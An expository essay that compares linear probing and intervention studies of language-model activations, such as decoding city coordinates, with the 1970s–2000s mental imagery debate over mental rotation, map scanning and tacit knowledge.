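# Do Language Models Hold Maps or Lists of Facts? Probing Evidence and the Mental Imagery Debate

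## Probes, activations and two kinds of representation

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how a text continues from very large amounts of text. Internally they work on lists of numbers, which researchers can record and try to decode. Researchers have used little more than weighted sums of these numbers to recover the latitude and longitude of cities, the years in which historical figures died and the positions of pieces on a game board. It is much less clear what these results show about the models.

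A researcher could decode the same map from a model that holds something like a map and from one that holds a large number of separate facts. In the first case, cities that are near each other in the world would have similar internal states, and the model would use that similarity to answer questions about distance. In the second, the model would hold facts such as which country a city is in and which language people speak there, and the researcher's decoder might turn these into a map that the model itself doesn't use.

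Psychologists and philosophers have argued about the same question in people since the early 1970s. Someone who counts the windows of their home from memory seems to be looking at an inner picture. The mental imagery debate is about whether the representation behind that experience is itself somewhat like a picture or more like a description. Much of the debate was about what would count as evidence for either view, and the obvious evidence often turned out not to favor either one.

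### How a transformer turns text into activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a starting vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. For example, "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. A stack of layers then revises the vector. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, the layers do this mainly through attention, which computes for every token a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with weights that reflect how relevant each one is (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). A small feed-forward network in each layer then transforms the vector at each position separately.

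Each layer adds its results to what is already there. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the vector as it reaches the layer, $a$ is what attention contributes and $m$ is what the feed-forward network contributes. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

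Probing results depend on where in the text a researcher takes the activations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses the names of places and historical figures. In Pythia-2.8B, an openly released model, 97% of these names span more than one token, with a median of three. Before the first layer, the vector at the end of such a name represents only the last token, and attention has to combine it with information from the earlier ones. Barenholtz therefore takes activations at the last token of the name, from a layer deep in the network. For places, layer 24 of 32 performed best on validation data.

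### Fitting and scoring a probe

A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to predict some chosen quantity from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

with one weight in $w$ for each number in the activation $h$, plus a constant $b$. To fit a probe for latitude, a researcher collects activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for $n$ cities whose latitudes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are known. The usual method, ridge regression, chooses the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

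$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The sum on the left measures the errors. The term on the right penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training cities. If the researcher first subtracts the averages from the activations (stacked as the rows of a matrix $H$) and from the latitudes, the solution is $w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Barenholtz tries 29 values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100,000 and keeps the one that best predicts training items left out of the fit.

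The score comes from cities that played no part in the fitting:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average latitude of those cities. A perfect probe scores 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

The decoder is kept simple because a complicated one might do the interesting computation itself, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Its success would then reveal little about the network. But even a linear probe is fairly powerful, because activations in models of this size contain thousands of numbers and $R^2$ tends to rise with the number of features a probe can use. Barenholtz therefore also compares representations after reducing all of them to 300 dimensions.

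### Changing an activation on purpose

A probe reads an activation without changing the model's computation. Li and colleagues describe how this can mislead. Suppose an activation has two parts, and the probe can read the state of the world from one, but the later layers use only the other. The probe would succeed even though the information it recovers doesn't affect the model's output.

To find out whether information has effects, researchers intervene. They change the activation while the model is running and observe what happens to its later activations or its output. The simplest intervention is an addition,

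$$h \rightarrow h + \gamma w$$

where $w$ is a direction taken from a probe and $\gamma$ sets the size of the push. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use this form on small networks that have learned Othello-like games, where a push can change the state the network encodes for one square. An older case, which Li and colleagues recount, comes from a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether a review was favourable. When the experimenters fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative continuations; when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones.

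Millière and Buckner treat probes and interventions as tests of two conditions that a genuine representation has to meet. A probe tests whether an internal state carries information about something, and an intervention tests whether the system uses that information. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. In their example, a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the activation, and shifting the activation toward "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably made the error because it misrepresented the subject's number. Together, these results are better evidence of representation than a successful probe or a disrupted output alone.

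Li and colleagues use "world model" for an internal state from which a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. If $\alpha$ turns the world $W$ into the network's input, $f_1$ is the computation up to some layer and $g$ is the probe, then $g(f_1(\alpha(W)))$ should at least approximately match a direct description $\varphi(W)$ of the world. A network can have a world model in this sense without working out what will happen next. The claim that it also contains a simulator, which does work this out, is stronger and needs its own evidence. Good behaviour does not establish that a network has even a world model, since a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe.

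Millière and Buckner define a world model more strictly. They require that the relations among a system's internal states mirror relations in the world, and that the system's success depend on this mirroring. The weaker usage, which Chawla and colleagues also adopt, has the advantage of leaving open whether a world model is a map or a list of facts.

### What the two sides of the imagery debate claimed

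The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn led the pictorial side. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) compared a mental image to the display that a computer draws on a screen from stored data. In their account, the mind builds a temporary spatial display from something more abstract in long-term memory, and other processes then inspect the display. People asked whether a horse's knees or the tip of its tail is higher off the ground often report that they know the answer only once they form an image.

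They called such images "quasi-pictorial" because they are not physical pictures. They also granted that images cannot be the only form of memory. The same image of John sitting could be used to think about John, his head or his bent knees, so something other than another image must pick out the relevant part.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn was the best-known critic. In *Mental imagery* (2002), he defends what he calls the null hypothesis, that people who reason with images use the same form of representation and the same processes as in any other reasoning. On this hypothesis, only the subject matter differs, because it includes how things would look. Pylyshyn admits that he does not believe the two kinds of thinking are exactly alike, but he objects that nobody has managed to say how they differ. Much of the debate was about reaction times, which seemed to show that people scan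 and rotate mental images as they would real objects.

This dispute was about format, or how a representation is built, but it is easily mistaken for a dispute about content, or what a representation is about. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson discusses an example that Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had used, a map of cities beside a chart of the distances between them. He observes that the two differ in format but have nearly the same content, although north and south cannot be recovered from the chart. Kosslyn and Pomerantz thought the map was better for seeing whether three cities lie on a straight line. Anderson replied that one can also do this with the chart, by checking whether two of the distances add up to the third.

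According to *Visual Imagery*, Kosslyn attributes the visual character of imagery to the underlying neural processes, while Pylyshyn suggests that it may only reflect special features of the content. The paper rejects Pylyshyn's attempts to identify those features, so the explanation based on content is also incomplete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that writers use "mental imagery" for the conscious experience of visualising, for picture-like representations that might cause the experience, and for representations of any sort that might cause it. Pylyshyn's side accepted that people have the experience but denied that it reveals the format of the underlying representation. Pylyshyn argues that even the experience of ordinary sight is unreliable evidence of format. People looking at a scene have the impression of a detailed panorama, yet when experimenters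 alternate two versions of a picture, viewers find it extremely hard to spot a difference, even a salient one near the centre.

Anderson makes the related point that a computer program could draw on a database of propositions and still report picture-like properties. He considers it a widespread fallacy that data with some property are best explained by assuming a representation with the same property. People who work with probes can easily make this mistake. A plot of decoded city coordinates looks like a map of the world, but the probe and the plotting software produced it. The activations could be in any format from which a weighted sum recovers the coordinates.

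### Propositional, analog and depictive formats

Anderson gives three classical features of a proposition. It is abstract, so "snow is white" and "la neige est blanche" express the same proposition despite their different wording. It has a truth value. It also obeys rules of formation, so NORTH-OF(Oslo, Rome) is well formed and NORTH-OF(Oslo) is not. A propositional format therefore has separable symbols for things and relations, which combine by rules into something that can be true or false. Anderson concedes that these features do not settle every case. Following standard usage in the debate, he counts networks of labelled associations as propositional and excludes arrays, pictures and simple lists, though he suggests that a list might qualify if it has an identifiable predicate and arguments.

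In an analog format, some magnitude of the representation varies systematically with the magnitude it represents, and processing depends on that variation. The standard example is the height of the column in a thermometer. If a printed list sets the names of larger cities in larger type, type size varies with population, but the format is not analog for a program that reads only the letters. An analog format in this sense can be implemented digitally. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kosslyn's theory, the leading one on the analog side, models images as digitised pictures in a program on a digital computer.

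A depictive format is the pictorial kind of analog format. Parts of the representation stand for parts of the scene, and distances between those parts stand for distances in the scene. Kosslyn and colleagues illustrate the condition on parts with an image of a car, in which the rear portion represents the rear of the car. The phrase "my car" also has parts, but "my" does not stand for a part of the car. Pylyshyn objects that parts correspond in any system that builds complex representations out of simpler ones, including sentences. This is true of the words in a well-chosen sentence but not of every piece one might cut out of it, and the objection does not address the condition on distances.

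Kosslyn's side also held that a depiction of a shape must include some size and orientation, while a description can omit both. Pylyshyn answers that the task may impose such requirements. For example, nobody can visualise a printed B that is neither upper nor lower case, because seeing a B means seeing one or the other. Kosslyn also held that the distances in a depiction need not be physical distances on a surface in the brain, as long as processes treat the representation as if it were laid out in space. Whether that idea explains anything became a separate dispute.

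### Eleven towns on a road

A small example shows how similar the formats can be. Eleven towns lie on a straight road, one at each kilometre mark from 0 to 10, and a network has to store the position of one town at a time. Code A stores the position as a single number. Code B stores ten yes/no facts, from "beyond km 0" to "beyond km 9", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Town at | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
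| km 0 | 0 | 0000000000 |
| km 3 | 3 | 1110000000 |
| km 4 | 4 | 1111000000 |
| km 7 | 7 | 1111111000 |
| km 10 | 10 | 1111111111 |

A linear probe reads the position exactly from both codes ($R^2 = 1$), using one weight of 1 for Code A and ten weights of 1 for Code B. Leaving a town out of the training set does not distinguish the codes either. Without the town at km 3, the facts "beyond km 2" and "beyond km 3" always agree in the training data, so ridge regression with a very small penalty divides the weight evenly between them, and the probe still puts the missing town at 3.

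Distances do not distinguish the codes either. Any two towns differ in as many facts as there are kilometres between them, so the towns at km 3 and km 7 differ in four. Engineers call this scheme a thermometer code, after a textbook example of an analog device.

The two codes differ for a house at km 3.5. Code A can store 3.5. In Code B, the house is beyond km 3 and not beyond km 4, so it has the same pattern as the town at km 4. An experimenter could set the fact "beyond km 3" to one half, and the probe would then read 3.5. The effect on the rest of the network would depend on the next step. If that step adds up the ten values, it gets 3.5 and uses it like any other position. If it compares each fact with a threshold, it treats the house as the town at km 3 or the town at km 4. How Code A's number is used also depends on the later step. That step might subtract the number from 10 to get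 the distance to the end of the road, or it might use the number only as a label, looking it up in a table that has entries for 0 to 10 and none for 3.5.

So Code B is analog for a step that counts the true facts, and works as a list of facts for a step that consults them one by one. Even then it is not fully propositional. Each fact is abstract and can be true or false, but a row of ten digits has no separate symbols for "beyond" and "km 4", and Anderson would probably class it with the simple lists. The format is a property of the code together with the operations that use it. Anderson held that experiments can test only such representation-process pairs, and he went on to argue from this that behaviour alone cannot reveal the format.

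### Four questions for any decoded map

The road example suggests four questions to ask about any finding on a language model. The answer to the first three could be yes for Code B, so decoding a map and showing that the model uses it may still not establish the representation's format.

1. Does the probe find more than the input gives away? If each town's name contained its kilometre, a decoder could get the position from the name and would not need the network. Real names give away less, but they give away a good deal. Barenholtz tested this with static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur near it, with no processing of context. Averages of these vectors over the words in a name predicted the coordinates of places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Such a figure is a floor, and only what a probe recovers above it can count as the model's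 own work. Li and colleagues make a similar demand when they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input.

2. Does the model use it? Here a researcher has to intervene and see whether the output changes in the way the new value calls for. A negative result is hard to interpret. Several layers may read and write the same information, as Li and colleagues note, and a change at one of them may not be enough.

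3. Are distances preserved? A high $R^2$ does not guarantee it. Take a Code C with eleven facts, "at km 0" to "at km 10", of which exactly one is true. A linear probe with the weights 0 to 10 reads the position perfectly, yet any two towns differ in exactly two facts, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the road. This code does fail when a town is missing from the training set: without km 3, the probe falls back on the average of the other towns and answers 5.2. Coarse knowledge can also pass for a map. A predictor that knows only whether a town is among the first six or the last five, and guesses the middle of that group, scores an $R^2$ of 0.75 with no information about order inside either group. Barenholtz therefore also measures how well probes order places within a country and people within a century, and tests them on continents that were absent from training.

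4. Are in-between values meaningful to the model? A probe cannot answer this, because it returns a number for any activation at all. Halfway between km 3 and km 7, Code A has the value 5, which belongs to a real town. Halfway between the same two towns, Code B has three ones, four halves and three zeros. The probe reads 5 from this as well, although the town at km 5 has the pattern 1111100000 and no town has halves. The test has to go through the model: a researcher puts an intermediate activation in place and observes whether the later layers treat it as an intermediate position. Choosing that activation takes some care. The activations for real values may lie along a bent curve, or manifold, and a straight line between two points on the curve can run through activations that the model never produces, so that a failure there may reflect a badly chosen activation and not the absence of a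 map.

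## Mental rotation and image scanning in people

In the 1970s, psychologists studied mental images by measuring how long people took to answer questions about them, because an experimenter cannot set someone's mental image halfway between two positions and observe the effect. If answers take longer for larger turns or longer distances, and the time increases regularly, the mind may be working through the turns or distances in between.

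### Turning figures built from cubes

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Each drawing showed an object made of ten cubes, joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, usually in different orientations. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Because a mirror image has all the same parts, people couldn't answer by spotting a feature that only one of the objects had. They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

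The angle between matching objects ranged from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. Half of the matching pairs differed by a rotation of the drawing on the page, like a photograph turned on a table. The other half differed by a rotation of the object about a vertical axis, which hides some surfaces and reveals others.

Response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects. Everyone took about 1 second when the objects had the same orientation and between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180° apart. Shepard and Metzler checked each person and each type of turn separately and found no significant curve in any of the 16 cases. They put the average speed at roughly 60° per second, which is the speed of someone whose time rises from 1 second to 4. Someone whose time rises to 6 seconds rotates at only 36° per second.

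People took no longer to compare objects turned in depth than objects turned on the page. This suggests that they work with the three-dimensional shape rather than the flat pattern, which changes much more when the object turns in depth. All eight participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and could not do this faster than a certain speed. When they knew the axis and direction of the turn in advance, their times still rose in a straight line with the angle and were at most 20% shorter, so they probably did not spend most of the time deciding which way to turn the object.

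### From a straight line to intermediate states

The result has the form

$$T(\theta) = a + b\theta$$

where $T$ is the response time, $\theta$ the angle between the objects, $a$ the time for everything that does not depend on the angle (looking at the drawings, pulling the lever) and $b$ the extra time per degree. At 60° per second, $b$ is about 17 milliseconds.

After subtracting $a$, a turn of 120° takes as long as a turn of 40° plus a turn of 80°. Physical turns add up in the same way, because an object turning to 120° has to pass through 40°. So if the mind represents the object at one orientation after another, and moves between them at a steady rate, we would expect the times to form a straight line when plotted against the angle.

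Other methods of comparing the objects would take the same time at every angle. A graphics program can rotate a figure by multiplying the coordinates of its corners by numbers that depend on the angle, which takes as many multiplications for 20° as for 160°. A person could also describe each object in terms that ignore orientation ("four cubes, then a right-angled bend") and compare the descriptions without rotating anything. The data count against people using either method, at least in its simplest version.

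The response times do not show what the intermediate states are like. Shepard and Metzler measured only when subjects moved the lever, and a process that jumped 5° at a time would have produced much the same line as a smooth one. So would a process that found the answer at once and then waited for a time proportional to the angle. Nobody proposed exactly that for rotation, but Pylyshyn's explanation of image scanning is close. Shepard took the rotation result as evidence for irreducibly analog representations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others disputed this despite the clarity of the data.

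### Scanning an island from memory

Stephen Kosslyn tested whether shifting attention across a mental image also takes longer over greater distances. In his first attempt, in 1973, people pictured an object such as a speedboat and shifted their attention from the motor to another part. They took longer to reach the anchor than the porthole, which was nearer. But there were also more parts between the motor and the anchor, so someone going down a memorised list of parts would also have taken longer.

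In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) separated the effect of distance from the effect of the number of items in between. They had twelve students picture three letters on a line, focus on one end, move to a named letter and report whether it was upper or lower case. The letter was about 5, 10 or 15 cm from the end, with no, one or two other letters in the way, and every distance occurred equally often with every number of intervening letters. People took longer when the distance was greater and when more letters were in the way, and neither factor changed the effect of the other. Distance mattered even with no letters in between, which a plain list of letters does not explain.

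Their best-known experiment used a map of a fictional island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. The 21 distances between pairs of these seven landmarks all differed by at least half a centimetre. Eleven students drew the landmarks from memory until all were within 0.64 cm of their true positions. They then pictured the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line, as fast as it could go while staying visible, and pressed a button when it arrived. If the named object was not on the map, they pressed a different button.

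Averaged over people, the times for the 21 pairs rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfectly straight line. Another group learned the same map and focused on the first landmark in the same way, but only had to say as fast as possible whether the second one was on the map. The correlation between their times and distance was 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues argued that if the delays came from an abstract network behind the image, with more links between distant landmarks, this group should have shown them too.

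Some of the results were less tidy. A third group zoomed in on the first landmark until the rest of the island was out of view. Zooming in should stretch the distances on the image, so that each centimetre of the map takes longer to scan, but distance added no more time for this group than for the group that imagined a flying speck. In an experiment with schematic faces, people moved their attention from the mouth to the eyes. Larger images took longer, as expected, but Kosslyn and colleagues could not correctly predict the times for full-size faces from those for half-size ones, whether they assumed that people had halved the length of the face or its area. Only the average of the two predictions fitted. If scanning time measures distance in mental images, it does so better within one image than between images of different sizes.

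The experiment with faces did help address another possible explanation, that people store nearby parts together in memory as one "chunk" and so reach them faster. Participants learned what size to imagine the face only after the drawing was out of sight. Kosslyn and colleagues therefore argued in 1979 that how participants first stored the face could not explain why size mattered.

### Pylyshyn's code box

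These controls were aimed at lists and networks, but Pylyshyn had a different objection. He asked whether the delays come from how the mind is built or from what people know about the things they imagine, and he illustrated the difference with a box.

The box gives out long and short pulses in a pattern. Two short pulses usually come before a single short pulse, but the order tends to reverse after the sequence long-short-long-short. An engineer who opened the box would not find a circuit responsible for this, because the pattern comes from English spelling. The pulses are Morse code for English words, with two shorts for "i", one short for "e" and long-short-long-short for "c", and the pattern is the rule "i before e except after c". If the same box sent words from a language with different spelling habits, the pattern would change without any change to the wiring.

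Pylyshyn uses the term cognitive architecture for the properties of the mind that do not change directly when a person learns something or adopts a new goal. He thinks most of the classic imagery results reflect what people know rather than this architecture. According to his tacit knowledge explanation, people asked to imagine something take this as a request to recreate what seeing it would be like, and they draw on what they know about that. They know that it takes time for something to cross a map, so they let time pass. The knowledge is tacit because people may be unable to state it, much as they can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why.

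Several of Pylyshyn's examples make it plausible that what people imagine depends on what they intend and believe. If someone asked to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz* finishes in ten seconds, we conclude that they did not do as asked, and we learn nothing about the speed of mental music. Someone who pictures a yellow filter over a blue one may see green, but they can make the overlap any colour they like, and people who do not know how filters combine usually get it wrong. *Seeing and Visualizing* also describes an experiment in which Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and had people try to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. People timed their attempts as if the rings fell at a constant speed and heavier rings fell faster, both of which are false. Pylyshyn expects people to imagine a dropped ball following the same mistaken physics, in which case the regular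 timing of the imagined fall would come from their beliefs.

The explanation can account for many results, however. People take longer to find a mouse's whiskers when they imagine the mouse as tiny. Kosslyn suspected that they might have fewer of the animal's properties in mind when the image is small, so he compared properties like a cat's claws and its head. Claws are more closely associated with cats, and people who were not using images confirmed them faster, but people using images found the head faster. This is good evidence against a list ordered by association, but Pylyshyn can reply that everybody knows small things are harder to see. He thinks most such experiments could hardly have come out differently, because if imagining did not resemble seeing, the obvious conclusion would be that people had misunderstood the instructions. That makes it hard to use such results as evidence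 against him, though by the same reasoning they should not support him either.

### Maps that people did not scan

Pylyshyn tests whether an effect comes from tacit knowledge by checking whether it is cognitively penetrable. If the effect comes from what people believe about the situation or what they are supposed to do, changing those beliefs should change the effect in a way that makes sense given the new ones. If it comes from the mind's architecture, it should stay the same. The test can rule out architecture as the cause but cannot establish it because, as Pylyshyn admits, some beliefs are so stubborn that telling people they are false has no effect.

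He applied it to scanning in two experiments. With Liam Bannon, he used a real map with a light at each location. As each light came on, the previous one went out. After working the lights themselves, people imagined the same map and pressed a button each time they could "see" a lit location. The time between presses did not depend on the distance between the lights. Nobody had asked these people to scan, but Pylyshyn says that is his point, because people can imagine crossing the map or hopping from place to place, as they prefer.

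In the other experiment, people focused on one place on a remembered map, shifted their focus to a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. They had to use the map and take the viewpoint of the second place, but they were not asked about travelling between the two. Again, distance had no effect on response times. This result is harder for Kosslyn to explain than the one from his own quick yes/no group, whose members could have answered from a memorised list of landmarks without looking at any image.

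So distance does not slow down every use of an imagined map. But choosing whether to scan is different from choosing how long scanning takes. A person at a real map can also glance straight at the beach or trace the road to it with a finger, and that choice is not evidence about the map or the finger. To show that knowledge sets the timing of scanning itself, an experiment should find that people who are scanning to solve a problem take more or less time when their beliefs about movement change. Neither of Pylyshyn's variants does this. He says that people can imagine scanning at whatever speed they like, which is surely true of a speck they have been told to imagine, but less clearly true when they need the scan to find something out.

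### Were people helping the experimenter?

Critics also pointed out that people in experiments often guess what the experimenter hopes to find and provide it, sometimes without meaning to. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics". Someone who has spent an hour imagining a speck flying across a map could easily guess that longer flights are supposed to take longer.

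The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* describes a 1983 test by Margaret Intons-Peterson. She had assistants run several imagery tasks, including map scanning and mental rotation, alongside versions in which people could see the map or figure. She led half of the assistants to expect people to do better with mental images and the other half to expect them to do better with visible materials. All the assistants read the same instructions aloud, but people did better in whichever condition their assistant expected them to. Videotapes eventually showed that this was because the assistants read more slowly and clearly when they expected good results.

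Kosslyn and Jolicoeur (1985), in *Is time to scan visual images due to demand characteristics?*, replied that longer distances had still taken longer in her data, whatever the assistants expected. The reply is fair on this point, because her assistants had expectations about which condition would go better but none about distance. Her experiment shows that such cues can reach participants even when assistants follow a script, but not that they produce the scanning effect. Kosslyn usually interviewed people afterwards as a safeguard. After the island experiment, nobody reported having suspected the hypothesis, even once they heard it. But people may have a hunch they cannot put into words, and they may also sense that the experimenter would rather they had not guessed.

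Demand effects and tacit knowledge are easy to confuse. Demand effects depend on what people believe about the experiment. Pylyshyn's explanation relies on people's tacit knowledge of how things look when they see them, which they could use without knowing what the experimenter wants. An experiment can therefore rule out demand effects without ruling out his explanation.

### Arrows and vanished dots

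Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker studied scanning without mentioning images, scanning or movement to participants. They showed people a few dots, removed the dots, and then showed an arrow in an unexpected place. People had to judge whether the arrow pointed to where any of the dots had been. People took longer when the dot was farther from the arrow, and they reported following an imaginary line from the arrow until they reached a dot or an empty region.

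Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, repeated this with 45 students and delays of up to ten seconds between dots and arrow. Average times rose by 19.4 milliseconds per centimetre from 1.5 to 12 cm, with a correlation of 0.96. The longest distance therefore took about a fifth of a second more than the 1.5 cm one, on top of roughly a second for everything else.

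The pattern did not hold when the arrow was right next to a dot. At a distance of 0 cm, people were unusually slow, and 37% of the time they failed to notice that the arrow was pointing at a dot, compared with about 8% at distances of 3 cm or more. Pinker and colleagues attribute this to imprecise memory. If someone remembers a dot slightly out of place, the arrow still points roughly towards it when the dot is far away, but the same error can put a nearby dot well to one side of the arrow.

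They used this odd result to test for demand effects. They described the whole experiment to 48 other students and asked them to guess the results. These students predicted that times would rise in a straight line and that errors would become more frequent with distance, but they did not predict the slow responses at 0 cm. If the people in the real experiment had been acting out their expectations, their results should have looked different.

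Pylyshyn was not persuaded. He thinks that crowding, or something else unrelated to scanning, caused a similar oddity in Finke and Pinker's earlier data, and that the important result is the students' correct prediction of the straight line. Pinker and colleagues also give the short distances a separate cause, so the two sides disagree less on this than they seem to, and the failed prediction is weak evidence about what produces the straight part of the line. Pinker and colleagues concede that people might in principle have timed their answers on purpose at the longer distances, though they find this increasingly far-fetched. Pylyshyn has never claimed that people can predict the results of psychology experiments, only that they know what seeing is like.

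Nobody told these people the distance, which is evidence against deliberate timing. To delay an answer by the right amount, they would first have had to work out how far away the dot was, and they did not know in advance which dot, if any, the arrow pointed at. They could have found the dot by simulating a gaze moving along the line until it met one, but that simulation would do what scanning does. That would seem to leave little disagreement about whether people scan, though the disagreement about format would remain.

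In another of Finke and Pinker's experiments, people saw where the arrow would be some time before it appeared. Distance then made no difference to response times, presumably because people had already worked out the direction from that spot to each dot and only had to compare it with the arrow. The distance effect therefore depended on what the task required, though the instructions never asked people to scan.

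Pylyshyn had also objected to experiments in which people look at a real surface while they imagine. The real distances on the surface could affect how long attention takes to move across it, even without a mental image. Pinker and colleagues therefore had 16 students memorise three dots and close their eyes. A recorded voice gave the arrow as a clock direction and a pair of coordinates. People missed 24% of the arrows that did point at a dot, and even a correct "no" took almost six seconds. Times rose across the three longer ranges of distance, but the shortest range was slower than the two middle ones. Pinker and colleagues again blame imprecise memory, and their calculation is reasonable. A dot that someone remembers 0.64 cm out of place is about 9.5° off the line at 3.8 cm, and they had told people to count anything within 10° as a hit. Even so, a rise across only three distances is a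 much weaker result than the one with eyes open. The concern about visible surfaces also remains. People scan faster with their eyes open, and *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut* (2020) attributes this to attention moving across the visible scene and calls for a re-evaluation of earlier results.

Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual Mental Imagery and Visual Perception*, dealt with crowding more directly. They arranged dots and arrows so that a longer distance did not bring the other dots closer to the arrow's line. Their 36 participants did the task with the dots in view, after a quarter-second flash, and from a mental image. Response times rose with distance at similar rates in all three conditions. When people in a further experiment had to build the image from long-term memory, they scanned more slowly, but those who scanned quickly in perception still tended to do so in imagery. If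 knowledge of what seeing is like explains this, it must include some sense of one's own scanning speed. This is possible, since Pylyshyn allows people to draw on skills such as judging when a moving object will arrive, but it requires people to know more than the flying speck did.

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) concluded that tacit knowledge does not completely explain imagery phenomena, if it explains them at all. The arrow experiments support the weaker claim, that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation. They make it unlikely that people scan only because they are asked to, or that they are acting out a result they expect. But they do not rule out a step-by-step search through stored coordinates, which would also take longer when the dot is farther away.

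### Rotation without a picture

In 1981 Pylyshyn called both scanning and rotation cognitively penetrable. By 2002 he had conceded that rotation probably is not, and that tacit knowledge does not straightforwardly explain it. This is a substantial concession because the most famous result in the field passes his own test.

Pylyshyn denies that mental rotation is evidence for mental pictures. If people turned an image as a rigid whole, they would not need to check it piece by piece, but when Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during the task, they found that people looked back and forth between the figures and compared particular features. Julian Hochberg and Leslie Gellman found that the effect of angle disappears when figures have distinctive landmarks. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, people judged whether a turned shape was part of another figure. The apparent speed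 of rotation depended on how complex the figure was and how difficult the comparison was, which would not happen if people were turning a rigid picture.

Pylyshyn proposes instead that the mind repeatedly computes what a figure, or part of one, would look like at a slightly different angle, because limited working memory makes one large jump impractical. Response times would then rise with the angle even if each stage were a structured description. This process passes through intermediate orientations, so Pylyshyn accepts much of what the linear rise in response times seemed to show. Whether the process is analog depends on how it represents the angle and how the next step uses that representation.

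Paper folding gives Pylyshyn a clearer case of the same kind. Roger Shepard and Christine Feng showed people flat patterns of squares and asked whether two arrows would meet when the paper was folded up. People took longer when more folds were needed. Pylyshyn compares this with finding the fourth letter after M. Most people have to go through N, O and P to get to Q, because they have learned which letter comes next but not which comes four later. Likewise, people know what one fold does and have to apply that knowledge once for each fold. They cannot skip the steps by thinking about the task differently, but the steps come from how their knowledge is organised, which can be as a list, as it clearly is for the alphabet.

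### What a reaction-time argument needs

To argue from reaction times that people use mental images, researchers have to meet three conditions. First, they have to measure the times, because a person's impression that an image turns slowly is not enough. Second, the times have to increase with the magnitude that the person is representing, and the experiment has to separate that magnitude from whatever usually varies with it. Kosslyn and colleagues did this by varying distance and the number of letters independently. Third, knowledge alone must not be able to explain the increase. People might take longer because they know how long a real journey takes, or because they are going through facts that they can only recall in order, as with the alphabet.

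The island map meets the first two conditions but does badly on the third, because the instructions described a journey. The arrow task does better on the third, since people had a reason to search along the line and weren't told to imagine anything moving. Rotation times don't change easily with what people believe, but repeating a small computation could produce the same times, and Anderson argued that some propositional process can always mimic an analog one. Applying any of this to a language model is also difficult, because a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however far apart two cities are or however large a turn is. A test would therefore have to measure something other than time.

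## Must a mental picture be laid out in physical space?

A language model's activations do not lie on a surface. When researchers say that the activations for two cities are close together, they mean that the two lists of numbers differ only a little, usually by the formula

$$d(h, h') = \sqrt{\sum_k (h_k - h'_k)^2}$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th number in the list. The formula does not depend on where the computer keeps the numbers. Someone could shuffle the order of the numbers in every activation and shuffle the model's weights to match, and neither the distances nor the model's output would change. If a depiction needs physical space, as a paper map does, then activations cannot depict anything. If distances that only a formula yields do not count as magnitudes of the representation, activations may not even be analog in the way that a map is.

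Kosslyn had the same problem with mental images, which he thought had distances without being physical pictures.

### Kosslyn's array

In 1979 Kosslyn and colleagues described a computer program that forms an image by filling in cells of a two-dimensional array. The array stands for a short-term memory, the visual buffer, which they think people also use for seeing. To form an image of a chair, the program first draws an outline from a stored file of points. It then looks up a list of facts and finds that chairs have cushions and that a cushion lies flush on the seat. It searches the array for the pattern of points that makes up a seat, works out how big the cushion should be, and draws it in. If the program has drawn the chair too small, it can't find the seat and doesn't add the cushion.

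The program therefore uses propositions, but it also needs the picture. It can draw the chair at any size and in any position, so it has to inspect the array to locate the seat.

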